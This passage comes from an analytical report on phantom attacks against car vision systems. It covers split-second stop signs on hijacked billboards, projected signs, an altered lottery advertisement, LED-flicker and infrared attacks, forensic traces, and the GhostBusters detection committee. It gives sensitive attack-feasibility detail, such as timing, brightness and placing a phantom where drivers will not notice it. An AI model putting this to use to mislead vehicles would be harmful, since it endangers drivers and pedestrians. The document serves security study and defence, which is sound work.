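For the billboard test, Nassi and colleagues picked a McDonald's advertisement at random from YouTube and added a stop sign to its upper left corner. They played it on a 42-inch television, powered by another car, in the middle of a closed road on their university campus. At the start of the road, they engaged Autopilot in a Tesla Model X with hardware 3, the newer of the two versions they tested. They report that as the car approached the screen, Autopilot identified the stop sign and immediately began to stop the car in the middle of the road.

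As an earlier section explained, the published durations of the stop sign conflict, and the shortest, 125 milliseconds, is probably a mistake. *Demo* gives neither the car's speed nor the number of runs. It also describes no comparison runs with the original advertisement, which would have shown whether the car was reacting to the sign or to the television itself, an obstacle in its path. The researchers report that Autopilot recognised the sign and then stopped, which makes it less likely that the car was reacting to the television.

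The screen was a television that the researchers controlled, although the summary of *Demo* and the subheading of the WIRED article both refer to an internet-connected digital billboard. The researchers did not intend to hack a real billboard, so they did not test the network part of the attack.

The researchers did not test the technique on a highway, but they told WIRED that it could easily be adapted to a digital highway billboard. The billboard's size would help, since a common American type is about 4.3 metres high, while a 42-inch television is about 52 centimetres high. A stop sign filling a quarter of the height would measure 13 centimetres on the television and a little over a metre on the billboard, which is larger than most real stop signs. The billboard's sign would look as large to the camera at 41 metres as the television's would at 5 metres.

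Other differences make the attack harder on a highway. A billboard stands beside the road, often well above it, whereas the television stood directly ahead. Traffic can block the view, and at highway speed the sign is in view for less time. The car may also ignore stop signs on a highway, or use a map to reject them. The test supports the claim that a brief sign on a screen can stop a Tesla under favourable conditions. It is unknown whether the same would happen with a real billboard, at highway speed, or in ordinary traffic.

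Nassi and colleagues also showed the Mobileye 630 a sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and it issued false notifications. The Mobileye cannot brake, so the test showed only that the device responds to a brief sign on a screen. It did, however, show the same mistake in a second product from a different manufacturer. The device had not responded to projected signs less than 16 centimetres across. If the same limit applied to screens, a sign on a 42-inch television would have to fill nearly a third of the height, making it harder to hide. On a highway billboard, 16 centimetres is under 4% of the height, though a sign that small would be detectable only from close by.

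### What daylight does to a projection

A projector can only add light to a surface, so the dark parts of a projected sign look the same as the surface did before. If the surface already receives A lux (lumens per square metre) and the projector adds P lux to the bright parts of the picture, those parts are (A + P)/A times as bright as the dark parts.

*Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and Liu, 2024) gives a typical output of 2,000 to 3,000 lumens for indoor projectors. A pocket projector may produce only about 100 lumens. The table uses typical light levels and assumes that the picture covers 2 square metres, roughly enough for an adult figure.

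| Existing light | Contrast with 100 lumens | Contrast with 2,500 lumens |
|---|---|---|
| Lit street at night (10 lux) | 6 to 1 | 126 to 1 |
| Around sunset (400 lux) | 1.13 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| Overcast day (10,000 lux) | 1.005 to 1 | 1.13 to 1 |
| Direct sun (100,000 lux) | 1.0005 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

At night, even the weak projector produces a clear picture. In direct sun, the stronger one brightens the surface by only about 1%, which a camera could hardly distinguish from the natural variation in a wall.

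The Mobileye still detected some projected signs at every hour of the day, though more often in the evening and at night. Nassi and colleagues projected the signs onto a white screen only 2.5 metres from the projector. The signs were probably also much smaller than a person, and shrinking a projected picture to a tenth of its area makes it ten times as bright. Shade may have helped as well. The daytime results are therefore a poor guide to what a projector could do from across a street. With the same lens, moving the projector from 2.5 to 10 metres away makes the picture four times as wide and a sixteenth as bright.

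Zhou and colleagues projected optimised patterns onto a one-tenth-scale model car indoors to stop two object detectors from finding it. They reported success rates of up to 100%, but only in low light. These rates do not apply to phantoms, because the attack hid an object, was designed with full knowledge of the detector, and required someone near the target. However, the limits of the projector also apply to projected phantoms. *SlowPerception* lists brightness and the availability of suitable surfaces as constraints on its own projector attack and on similar ones.

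### Surfaces and viewing angles

The surface affects a projection's brightness and shape. Asphalt reflects much less light than a white wall, so the same picture looks dimmer on it. Bricks and leaves add their own texture, and the surface's colour limits the colours the projector can produce. A car's headlights can also wash out a picture directly ahead.

Some detectors recognise signs projected onto surprisingly poor surfaces. In a preliminary test for *bAdvertisement*, the researchers projected road signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h, and the Mobileye read the signs as valid. The researchers concluded that it ignored a sign's surroundings as well as its colour. One tree is limited evidence for such a general conclusion, though leaves are a highly implausible place for a road sign.

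Viewing angle is a greater problem when the picture lies on the road. In the camera's view, a flat road stays below the horizon, which is level with the camera. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, the head of a real adult 20 metres ahead appears above the horizon, but no picture on the road surface can appear that high. To look half a metre tall at that distance, a projected figure would have to stretch along 10 metres of road, and to look a metre tall it would need 40 metres. The projector would have to spread its light over that whole area, making the picture much dimmer.

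A figure projected onto the road also has the right proportions from only one viewpoint. If the car drives 10 metres closer, a figure that appeared half a metre tall appears 75 centimetres tall, because the camera sees its far end from a steeper angle. A detector may still classify it as a person, since people vary in height. A picture on a wall or an upright screen keeps roughly the right proportions throughout the approach, which is one reason to expect phantom signs on buildings and billboards to work from farther away than phantom people projected onto the road.

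The attacker also has to switch the projection on at the right moment. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a test in which a fixed projector shows false lane lines on a track. The projector stands where the vehicle is calculated to be after five seconds, switches on at that moment and stays on for the rest of the eight-second attack period. This timing is straightforward on a track, where every run starts from the same place. On a public road, the attacker would have to watch for the car or leave the projection on, in which case it would no longer be a split-second phantom.

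### What a roadside screen can show

Screens produce their own light, so they avoid most of the daylight problem. Outdoor light-emitting diode (LED) billboards can reach several thousand candelas per square metre, roughly ten times the brightness of an ordinary television. White paint under an overcast sky reflects about 2,500 candelas per square metre, so a phantom on a billboard could look about as bright as a real sign. In direct sun, the real sign would be several times brighter, but the screen would usually remain readable. At night, a screen could be bright enough to overexpose part of the camera's picture, though operators normally dim their screens after dark.

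The spacing of the LEDs limits how small a phantom can be. On a billboard with one LED cluster every 16 millimetres, a metre-wide sign is about 62 clusters across, enough for a recognisable stop sign. A sign 20 centimetres wide is only about 12 clusters across, too few for clear lettering.

Two rates affect how a camera records an LED screen. The frame rate is how often the video image changes, which limits when a phantom can appear or disappear. The refresh rate is how often the LEDs repeat their pattern of pulses while showing a single frame. At 1,000 refreshes a second, each cycle takes one millisecond. In bright light, a camera may collect light for only half a millisecond and capture just part of a cycle, which can leave some rows dark or change their colour. A longer exposure covers several cycles and records the complete picture. Single-chip projectors can cause a similar problem because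 they show red, green and blue light in turn.

Many real road signs use LEDs, so carmakers already have to handle electronic signs. Mobileye states that its speed-assistance system recognises temporary and variable digital signs as well as printed ones. A designer therefore cannot stop phantoms by making the car ignore every sign on a screen.

The camera's viewing angle limits how long a car has to detect a roadside phantom. Suppose a billboard stands 15 metres to one side of the car's path, and the camera covers 25 degrees to either side. The billboard leaves the camera's view about 32 metres before the car reaches it. If the car can first recognise the phantom from 100 metres, it has 68 metres in which to do so, or 4.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.3 seconds at 105 km/h.

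If the billboard showed a half-second stop sign once every ten seconds, about 44% of cars at the lower speed would have the whole flash in view, compared with about 18% at the higher speed. The attacker could show it more often, but drivers would then have more chances to notice. Fewer cars would react than these figures suggest, because some would not detect the sign or would not act on it.

How noticeable a phantom is also depends on what the billboard normally shows. The McDonald's advertisement was a video, in which a small change lasting a few frames could be hard to spot. Many American states require digital billboards along highways to hold each picture still for several seconds. An intruder could ignore that rule, but a stop sign flashing in a still picture would be easier to notice than one in a busy video.

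### Billboards that intruders have taken over

Events in 2026 provide better evidence for the network part of the attack than the researchers had in 2020. On 29 October, sexually explicit footage appeared on an electronic billboard on the 26 July Corridor, a busy highway connecting Cairo with its western suburbs. TechSpot's *Digital billboards across the globe hacked to show porn* (2026) reports that the screen stretched across the highway and that drivers stopped.

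A group calling itself Leakers$ claimed responsibility. It told Saher (2026), in *Egypt billboard hack raises questions for intelligence-linked operator*, that it had exploited a flaw in the software that runs LED displays. It also claimed to have found thousands of exposed systems in about two hours and gained access to screens in countries including Iraq, Malaysia, Brazil and China. Arntz's *Hackers put porn on public billboards* (2026), written for the security company Malwarebytes, likewise describes access through remote management software. IBTimes UK's *Advertisement Billboard Reportedly Hacked To Display Porn Video on a Highway* (2026) reports an investigation into a suspected cyberattack on screens in several countries.

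The footage in Giza is well documented, but the number of exposed systems is the group's own claim, and the group had an obvious interest in a high number. Even so, the incident is close to what a phantom attack would require, because someone put a video of their choice on a screen directly above fast traffic, apparently without going there. An attacker would need the same kind of access to replace an advertisement with an edited copy.

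People have also tampered with smaller signs. Digital Signage Today's *Georgia school digital sign flashes porn image* (2026) describes a hacked sign at an elementary school in the US state of Georgia. In September, according to Digital Signage Today's *Mobile digital sign hacked in Toronto* (2026), someone changed a portable traffic sign to show profanity and messages against the US government. Portable signs often have controls on the trailer, so whoever changed the Toronto sign may not have broken in over a network.

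In May 2025, before the Egyptian case, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in Samsung's MagicINFO 9 Server, a program for managing digital signs, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The listing does not mean that anyone altered a display, since intruders can want such a server for other reasons, such as running malicious software. But the program is designed to send content to screens, and one server may control many of them.

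Public reports of hacked billboards probably overrepresent conspicuous cases. Pornography and political slogans get reported because the intruder wants people to see them. A stop sign shown for half a second might go unreported even if it worked, since drivers would know only that their cars had braked. The lack of known phantom attacks on billboards is therefore weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be if everyone could see such attacks. It is still some evidence, because repeated braking at one place would eventually attract attention.

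The Toronto case also points to a problem that phantom defences would not solve. If an intruder changed the number on an electronic speed-limit sign, the sign would still be solid and in its proper place, so neither a depth sensor nor a map that recorded only the sign's location would reveal the change. The car would need a separate source for the current limit, such as a digitally signed message from the road authority.

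### A speed limit hidden in a lottery advertisement

Nassi and his co-authors expected digital billboards to become harder to attack, partly because their own 2020 study had drawn attention to the risk, so in *bAdvertisement* (2022) they looked at printed advertisements. In their scenario, an attacker gets into a printing house's computer network and alters an advertisement before it is printed. The staff don't notice the change, and workers put the advertisement on a bus or billboard. The attacker needs network access only once and never has to visit the road.

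The researchers chose a lottery advertisement because its winning numbers, each in a circle, resembled speed-limit signs. They changed the middle number from 35 to 30 because the Mobileye 630 PRO recognises a 30 km/h limit but not a 35 km/h one. They printed the altered advertisement and attached it to the back of a car to imitate an advertisement on a bus. A Renault Captur fitted with the Mobileye then followed that car around a closed car park.

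The Mobileye displayed a limit of 30 km/h in one demonstration and 50 km/h in another, each read from a different lottery number. *bAdvertisement* presents the first as an attempt to slow a car down and the second as an attempt to speed one up.

The 50 was already in the original advertisement, so the second demonstration needed no attacker, and the unaltered advertisement could presumably have caused the same false reading on any road. This supports the broader point that the Mobileye could mistake ordinary print for a road sign, but it weakens the case that the break-in added much. It also makes the outcome hard to control, because with both numbers in view, an attacker who wanted the car to read 30 might get 50 instead.

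The study gives no success rate. The test recorded only what appeared on the Mobileye's display, so it did not establish the study's conclusion that such advertisements can cause cars to slow down or speed up. The researchers simulated the printing-house break-in by editing the advertisement themselves, much as they had used a television in place of a hacked billboard.

They argued that printing houses would be easier to break into than digital billboards, whose owners had been warned of the danger, but they reported no security tests of either. The hijackings of 2026 suggest that they overestimated the warning's effect on at least some operators.

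They proposed adding a QR code to every real sign, giving its type and location. The earlier study of the Mobileye also proposed including a digital signature in the code to prevent forgery. A car would ignore any sign without a valid code. If someone copied a genuine code onto an advertisement elsewhere, the location in the code would not match the car's, although false GPS signals could hide the mismatch. As with roadside transmitters, the rule would be safe only where nearly every real sign had a readable code.

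### Print compared with screens

With a printed phantom, the attacker loses the control over timing that defines a split-second attack. The lottery numbers stayed in the Mobileye's view for as long as it followed the advertisement. This gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and the attacker doesn't need to know how long detection takes. But for weeks the image has to look innocent to everyone who sees it, which limits what it can show. A stop sign or a pedestrian in the middle of the road is much harder to disguise than a speed limit, which can pass as a lottery number.

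The attacker also cannot choose the victim or withdraw the picture. An advertisement on a bus might appear first on a motorway and then outside a school, with different consequences in each place. Unlike a sign shown on a fixed billboard, a sign shown on a bus moves with the traffic, as traffic lights carried on a truck do, so software that tracked its position could reject it.

An attacker who hijacks a digital billboard can show a phantom road sign for half a second at a chosen time, then restore the original advertisement. This requires no physical change at the roadside, so investigators would have to look for records on the billboard's computer or the operator's network, or for video from a passing car.

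A printed advertisement leaves physical evidence, which investigators can photograph and compare with the advertiser's original artwork. In the lottery example, they would find a 30 instead of a 35. That would lead them to the printing house but not necessarily to the attacker, who might have changed the file weeks earlier from another country.

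## Whether drivers notice and what evidence remains

Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers behind the 2020 study, told WIRED that when a phantom makes a car brake, "the driver won't even notice at all." He added that the car would react and its driver would not understand why. The driver will certainly notice hard braking but may miss the image that caused it.

Drivers are unlikely to miss a phantom that stays visible. Moiseev writes that distorted perspective, uneven edges and unnatural colours make projected images very easy for people to tell from real objects. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, however, describes phantoms as looking authentic to people as well as to cameras. That is more plausible for the lane lines projected in that study, since real lane lines are also flat, than for a pedestrian. To go unnoticed, a phantom sign or person therefore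 has to be brief, appear where few people look, or both.

### Choosing a dull part of the advertisement

The researchers developed an algorithm for placing a phantom in an advertisement. According to the WIRED article, it identified key blocks of pixels so that a road sign could appear for half a second in the "uninteresting" portions of the picture. In *Demo*, Nassi and colleagues also mention using an algorithm to find the most suitable frame, which determined when the sign should appear.

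The 2020 paper by Nassi and colleagues cites SURF, a standard method for finding distinctive points in an image, such as corners and sharp changes in contrast. These points tend to cluster on faces, lettering and products, where viewers also tend to look, so a block of the image far from most of them is a reasonable guess at a place viewers ignore. The patent application *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023) describes the same approach, with the phantom shown for only as many frames as the car's camera needs.

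The guess has two weaknesses. A red octagon stands out more against a plain background than among other bright objects, so the dullest block may be a poor place to hide one. The method also uses only the picture, whereas a driver's gaze depends on the road and the traffic. In *Billboard in Focus* (2026), the best method for estimating from a single image how long drivers look at a billboard was only 66.3% accurate.

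The team seems not to have tested whether people notice the image. *Demo* calls it "hard to perceive" but gives no measurements. *MobilBye* reports how briefly a sign could appear and still register on the Mobileye, but not whether anyone in the car saw it. The abstract of the 2020 paper lists experiments on the Tesla, the Mobileye and a defence, but none on human observers. The patent application gives a tenth of a second as an example of a display too short for a driver to notice, but cites no evidence. Mirsky's statement is therefore best read as an expectation.

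Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) classify phantoms differently in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, listing depthless images among the attacks visible to humans.

*bAdvertisement* uses "undetectable" in another sense. It says that human drivers could not detect the speed limit hidden in its lottery advertisement. Anyone could read the number 30, but drivers would probably not realize that a car might treat it as a speed limit, although the paper reports no test of this. The same reasoning does not apply to a stop sign, because drivers would also recognize it as an instruction to stop.

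### What people see in a fraction of a second

People can recognise images shown for much less time than any phantom that has fooled a car. In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996), Thorpe, Fize and Marlot flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked 15 people to respond if there was an animal in the picture. The participants averaged 94% correct, though they had not seen the photographs before. A 125-millisecond phantom lasts about six times as long as those flashes, and a 500-millisecond one lasts 25 times as long.

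However, those participants were watching the screen, knew what to look for and had nothing else to do. Mack and Rock, in *Inattentional Blindness* (1998), tested people who were busy with another task. They showed a cross for 200 milliseconds and asked which of its arms was longer. After a few rounds, an unexpected shape appeared near the cross, and about a quarter of the participants failed to report it. When the cross was off to one side and the shape appeared exactly where they were looking, well over half missed it.

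A driver's situation when watching traffic is closer to the second experiment than to the first. Most people in the second experiment noticed the unexpected shape in the first arrangement, but the display was almost empty, unlike a street. The two experiments make it plausible that many drivers would miss a brief stop sign on a billboard, but they do not support the claim that none would notice.

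Something that appears suddenly at the edge of vision often attracts the eyes, but an eye movement usually takes about 200 milliseconds to begin. A driver who reacted to a 125-millisecond phantom would therefore look too late. With a 500-millisecond phantom, they would have roughly a quarter of a second to look at it directly, more than ten times as long as in the animal experiment. The Tesla, which can brake, needs a longer display than the Mobileye, which can only warn, so the more dangerous attack is also easier to see. Cuts and movement in a video advertisement would help hide the sign's sudden appearance.

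Whether a driver sees a phantom also depends on chance. Suppose a billboard is in view for 4.9 seconds, as in the earlier example at 50 km/h, and a driver glances at it once for half a second at a random moment. The glance overlaps with a half-second phantom about 21% of the time and with a 125-millisecond phantom about 13% of the time. Cutting the phantom's duration by three-quarters lowers the risk of its being seen by less than half, because the chance of overlap also depends on the length of the glance. If ten such drivers each pass during a separate half-second flash, the chance that none of them is looking at the billboard during the flash is about 9%.

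*Billboard in Focus* cites studies showing that billboards can capture drivers' gaze and delay their reactions. A driver looking at the billboard is therefore more likely to see the phantom but may be slower to respond when the car brakes.

Drivers who rely on automation may not be looking at the billboard or the road, and someone reading a phone would miss a phantom however long it appeared. When Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was for fully attentive drivers, Mirsky replied that people do not pay full attention while using it.

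Eye tracking alone would not show whether drivers notice the altered advertisement. CEDR's *ADVERTS D1.1 Literature Review*, prepared for Europe's national road authorities, defines dwell time as the total time a driver's eyes rest on an object, and defines attention separately because people can look at something without taking it in. A convincing test would put people in a driving simulator, show some of them the altered advertisement and others the original, and ask afterwards what they had seen.

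### Records that could reveal a phantom

Nassi and colleagues' claim about evidence varies in strength. Their project page states that phantom attacks leave no evidence at the scene. The WIRED article says in one place that a hijacked billboard would leave "little evidence" and in another that the attacks leave no physical evidence. The claim of no physical evidence is the most defensible, because light leaves no mark on a wall or screen, whereas a sticker on a road sign stays until someone removes it.

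But a phantom works only if a camera can see it, so other cameras with a similar view can record it too.

| Record | What it could show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dashcam or nearby security camera | The phantom itself, with the time | The device may record over the footage |
| The car's own camera footage | The phantom from almost the same viewpoint as the detector's | Many cars do not save it |
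| Driver-assistance log | That the system detected a stop sign and braked for it | Often only the manufacturer can read it |
| Event data recorder | Speed and use of the pedals just before a crash | It stores no pictures |
| Billboard playback log | Which file the screen played, and when | An intruder may have altered the log or the file |

A dashcam running at 30 frames a second would capture a half-second phantom in about 15 frames. In a typical wide-angle high-definition recording, a metre-wide sign 40 metres away would be about 20 pixels across, enough to make out a red octagon but probably not its lettering. Investigators could review the seconds before the braking one frame at a time, which a driver cannot do.

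Footage of a phantom may not be kept. Most dashcams record in a loop and save a clip only after an impact or when the driver presses a button. Tesla's built-in dashcam can save the last several minutes, but only if someone has set it up. A driver who noticed nothing unusual outside the car has little reason to save the footage, so a phantom that goes unnoticed is also less likely to leave a lasting record.

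An event data recorder, which stores data from the last few seconds before a crash, would be less useful. Under American rules, it must store data if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared changes the speed by only 4.3 km/h in that time, so a sudden stop without a collision would not normally trigger it. After a collision, the data could show that the car had slowed without the driver pressing the brake. That would suggest that the driver-assistance system had braked, but it would not show what the system had detected.

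The system's log could fill that gap if it stored the detection. A recorded stop sign where none exists would be strong evidence of a false detection, and a saved image could show whether a billboard had caused it. Manufacturers keep some data of this kind, since Tesla's records supplied most of the phantom-braking incidents that NHTSA counted. Because so many incidents involved no known attacker, an attack could easily be mistaken for an ordinary malfunction. Several cars braking at the same spot would be more suspicious than a single car braking there.

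Billboard operators commonly log what each screen plays so that they can bill advertisers. If the intruder uploaded a new file, the log might list it. If they replaced an advertisement with an edited copy under the same name, the log would look normal, but comparing the edited copy with the advertiser's original would reveal the change if the copy was still there. Login records on the operator's server might show where the intruder connected from. An intruder with full control could delete much of this evidence, but not copies that the operator kept elsewhere.

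Dashcam footage can prove that a phantom appeared but offers little evidence of who was responsible. Server records may help identify the intruder, though they don't show that any car reacted. If the projector was on a drone, investigators would depend on witnesses, security cameras and any radio identification the drone transmitted. The attack can leave a good deal of evidence, but most of it is digital and short-lived, so someone has to suspect an attack soon enough to collect it.

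### Stripes that only a camera records

Two other attacks can work even when the driver is watching the road, because they use light that is invisible to people or changes in ways they cannot see. Both alter how a camera reads a real sign, but they are not phantom attacks because they cannot create a pedestrian or stop sign where none exists.

GhostStripe, the attack that Guo and colleagues built, uses an LED near a traffic sign. The LED flickers faster than people can perceive (the limit is 50 to 90 cycles a second, according to the paper), so it looks to a driver like a steady lamp lighting the sign.

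Many car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another. If a new row starts every 15 microseconds and the LED changes colour every millisecond, each colour covers about 67 rows, and the sign appears striped. For row v and column u, the brightness in each colour is:

I(u, v) = I_amb(u, v) + I_LED(u, v) × g(v)

I_amb is the picture under ordinary light, I_LED is what the LED would add at full power, and g(v) is the LED's average output, from 0 to 1, while row v is exposed. If the exposure lasts for a whole flicker cycle, g is the same for every row and the stripes vanish. Stronger ordinary light also makes the stripes fainter relative to the rest of the picture.

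Earlier attacks of this kind fooled models on single frames. On a moving car, the stripes drift across the sign and the model's output keeps changing, which could alert the car to a fault. The first version of GhostStripe tracks the vehicle and adjusts the flicker to keep the stripes steady. It made the model misread the sign in up to 94% of frames, but the attacker could not choose which wrong result it gave. The second version lets the attacker choose and succeeded up to 97% of the time, but it needs a sensor clipped to the camera's power wire inside the victim's car.

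Guo and colleagues ran these tests outdoors with a camera model used in the reference design for Baidu's Apollo driving system. They mainly targeted the classifier, which identifies a sign after a detector has found it. They also built GhostBuster, a software defence meant to restore the sign's normal appearance. It brought accuracy back to 80% in more than half of the trials, but to 100% in only just over 5% of them.

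### An infrared display in front of the sign

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, June 2026) describes a display made of spinning blades that carry infrared LEDs. The blades turn so fast that people see through them, and people cannot see the infrared light. A camera without an infrared filter records a bright, usually magenta shape over part of the sign.

The camera records the whole shape only if its exposure lasts for at least one full rotation. At 50 rotations a second, one rotation takes 20 milliseconds. In bright daylight a camera may expose for only a millisecond, which would require 1,000 rotations a second. The attack is therefore limited to dim conditions.

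The researchers tested it on 12 image-recognition models at distances of 5 to 20 metres, using a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign. These are the shares of frames that five of the models got wrong when a 30-centimetre display showed a full circle in front of the stop sign:

| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on German signs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
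| ConvNeXt small, trained on German signs | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11 | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base, trained on German signs | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the LEDs off and the blades still spinning, the first two models read the stop sign correctly in every frame, so the infrared light caused their errors. Most models recovered at 5 metres, but that may be too late, because a car at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop in the simulations described earlier.

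The display's position also mattered. When Kühr and colleagues deliberately placed it badly, over part of the letter S, the error rate at 5 and 10 metres fell to about 5% or less for both models they tried.

The researchers also drove a car towards the speed-limit sign in an indoor car park, starting 30 metres away and going no faster than 10 km/h. Over five runs with a 15-centimetre display, seven models misread between 23% and 98% of frames, so the attack still works when the car is moving slowly. The researchers did not test a commercial driver-assistance system. Its camera may have a filter, and its sign memory may retain a correct reading from any frame in which the attack fails.

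An infrared filter stopped the attack. With the same image sensor, the two models tested went from misreading every frame to reading every frame correctly. Some designers leave the filter out to improve vision at night, and it is hard to add to cars already on the road, so the researchers also wrote software that looks for the colour pattern infrared light leaves on that particular sensor. The software detected between 55% and 99% of attacked images, depending on the set-up, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 normal ones.

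Both attacks need equipment at or near the sign, so neither matches the phantom's main advantage in avoiding investigators. The infrared display would also complicate the video evidence, because a driver's dashcam with an infrared filter would show an ordinary stop sign while the car's own camera recorded a bright circle in front of it.

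## Detecting phantoms with the camera alone

Current Teslas use neither radar nor lidar, so they can't check what the camera detects against either sensor. Waiting longer before accepting a detection would be too dangerous when the object looks like a pedestrian, because it might be real. The most direct defence for these cars is software that examines the camera image for evidence that an object is fake.

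Nassi and colleagues published a defence of this kind, GhostBusters, together with their 2020 attack. It leaves the car's object detector unchanged and checks each sign the detector finds. It is unrelated to the similarly named GhostBuster, the defence against invisible stripes.

The researchers compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects by eye and listed seven possible clues: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four. According to the researchers' patent application, the other three could also reveal a phantom. A projected sign may not match any regulation size, its slant may not fit its position in the frame, or it may be blurred where the surface lies outside the projector's range of focus.

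### One projected sign, four networks

Suppose someone projects a stop sign onto a brick wall beside a road at night. The car's object detector finds the sign and draws a box around it. GhostBusters then makes four small pictures from the camera footage and passes each to a separate convolutional neural network, a model that learns visual patterns from labelled examples. The picture sizes below come from the patent application's example.

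The surface network receives a tight, full-colour crop of the sign, 128 pixels square. Lines of mortar run through the sign's red background and white letters, which would not happen on a painted metal plate. The researchers trained this network on real and projected signs so that it would associate such textures with phantoms.

The light network receives the same crop as a map of brightness, without colour. For each pixel, the software keeps only the largest of the red, green and blue values, so a red pixel with values of 200, 30 and 40 becomes 200. A real sign at night reflects light from headlights and street lamps, but a projector adds its own light, and the researchers found that phantom signs usually look brighter than real ones.

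For the context network, the software cuts out an area around the sign equal to a ninth of the frame, shrinks it to 128 pixels square and blanks a 45-pixel square in the middle to hide the sign. The picture now shows a brick wall around the blank square, and no post. The network estimates from the surroundings alone whether a road sign would belong there.

The depth network uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved between two consecutive frames. As a car drives forward, nearby things shift more than distant ones. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its camera records 30 frames a second with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A real sign 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side shifts by about 3.6 pixels between frames. A wall 60 metres away that appears right beside the sign in the picture shifts by only 1.2 pixels. If the sign is instead projected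 on a wall 20 metres away, the sign and the bricks around it shift together. The software converts these movements into colours so that an ordinary image network can process them.

GhostBusters uses the numbers that each network computes just before its final classification, because counting only the classifications would discard information about how strong each piece of evidence was. In the patent application's example, each network supplies four numbers, 16 in all. A fifth network, the combiner, uses them to classify the sign as real or phantom. The driver-assistance system then decides whether to act on the sign.

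The researchers call this design a committee of experts. They chose it because they expected a single network to rely too heavily on brightness, the easiest clue to learn from projected signs. Such a network could fail when an attacker used a dimmer projector or a different surface.

### The night-time test

To collect examples, the researchers drove city streets at night with a dashcam, first past real signs and then past phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. According to the patent application, they used 40 types of phantom sign. An existing traffic sign detector found and cropped the signs in both sets of footage.

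They used 80% of these images, 20,432, for training and the other 5,108 for testing. The context network needed different examples, so they made a third set of 20,658 road images with the centre blanked out. The network had to distinguish places where a sign had stood before the blanking from places where there had never been one.

With the threshold set so that the GhostBusters committee rejected no real signs in the test, it caught 99.4% of the phantoms. A single network trained on the same task caught 97.6%, so it missed four times as many. The patent application again lists 99.4% for the committee but only 90.6% for the single network, so the size of the committee's advantage is uncertain.

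GhostBusters is also small and fast. Its networks have about a million adjustable values in total, compared with about 144 million in VGG19, a well-known image recognition model. GhostBusters took an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign when checking batches of 500 signs on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card. Checking signs one at a time is less efficient, and a car's computer may be slower. But a new frame arrives only every 33 milliseconds, so a check that took ten times as long would still keep up with one or two signs in view.

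Similarity between the training and test images is a larger concern. A dashcam records many nearly identical frames of the same sign. If some went into training and others into the test, the networks could do well partly by recognising familiar scenes. The researchers reduced this problem by including some test phantoms on surfaces that did not appear in the training images, but with only nine surfaces in total, few must have been new.

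### What each clue contributes

The researchers also tested smaller committees, a procedure known as an ablation study. The patent application gives the share of phantoms that each combination caught with no false positives on the test images:

| Networks used | Phantoms caught |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Context and light | 22.1% |
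| Context and depth | 72.5% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Context, surface and depth | 98.7% |
| Context, light and depth | 98.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

The light network alone caught either 1.7% or 17% of phantoms; a misprint makes the figure unclear. Low scores for single networks make sense because a real sign is also flat, which limits what depth can reveal, and a wall beside a road is a plausible place for a sign. Weak clues can still be useful together, since light and depth combined caught 98.5%.

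The zero for surface and light is harder to explain, because surface alone caught 79.6% of phantoms. To avoid every false positive, the threshold has to be higher than the score of the most phantom-like real sign. In this combination, at least one real sign must have scored as high as the most obvious phantom, so any threshold that spared every real sign also missed every phantom. Adding light to context and surface also lowered the result, from 98.6% to 66.7%.

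A score at zero false positives can therefore depend on a single unusual image. This may be why the single network has two very different published scores, since retraining it could change how it scored that image. Small differences between the highest scores are unreliable for the same reason. The fourth network raises the result from 99.3% to 99.4%, which is too little to show that context helps.

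A high AUC can hide this problem. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen phantom scores higher than a randomly chosen real sign. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for an earlier detector based on context, reflected light and surface. A detector can reach that value and still give a few real signs such high phantom scores that no threshold is safe.

At least one network disagreed with the others on 90% of the test images. In one example from the patent application, the context network misclassified a real sign as a phantom, but the light network classified it correctly. In another, the light network misclassified a phantom as real, but the surface network detected it. The combiner classified both correctly.

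### Attacks on the detector itself

An attacker who knew about GhostBusters would try to fool it as well as the car. The researchers tested GhostBusters against eight white-box attacks, which use a model's internals to calculate changes to an image that make it give the wrong answer. Against these attacks, the committee's accuracy was on average more than 50% higher than any individual network's.

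This supports using a committee, but beating weak alternatives does not show that the committee is secure. A committee that was right only 70% of the time would still beat a network that was right 15% of the time by more than 50 percentage points. The comparison also tests each network alone and as part of the committee, so it is better evidence about an attacker who defeats one clue than about one who optimises against all four together.

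The researchers' stronger argument is that the attacker controls the projector's light but not the wall's texture, position or apparent motion as the car approaches. Choosing a smooth white wall would remove the surface clue, but the wall would still be an odd place for a stop sign, and the projected sign would still appear to move with the wall. The ablation results support this, because the context, light and depth networks caught 98.7% of phantoms without the surface network.

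The argument is weaker for a hacked billboard, because an attacker who controls the whole screen also controls the picture around the sign, and therefore much of what the context network receives. The attacker still can't control the screen's apparent movement.

### Conflicting figures for seven sign detectors

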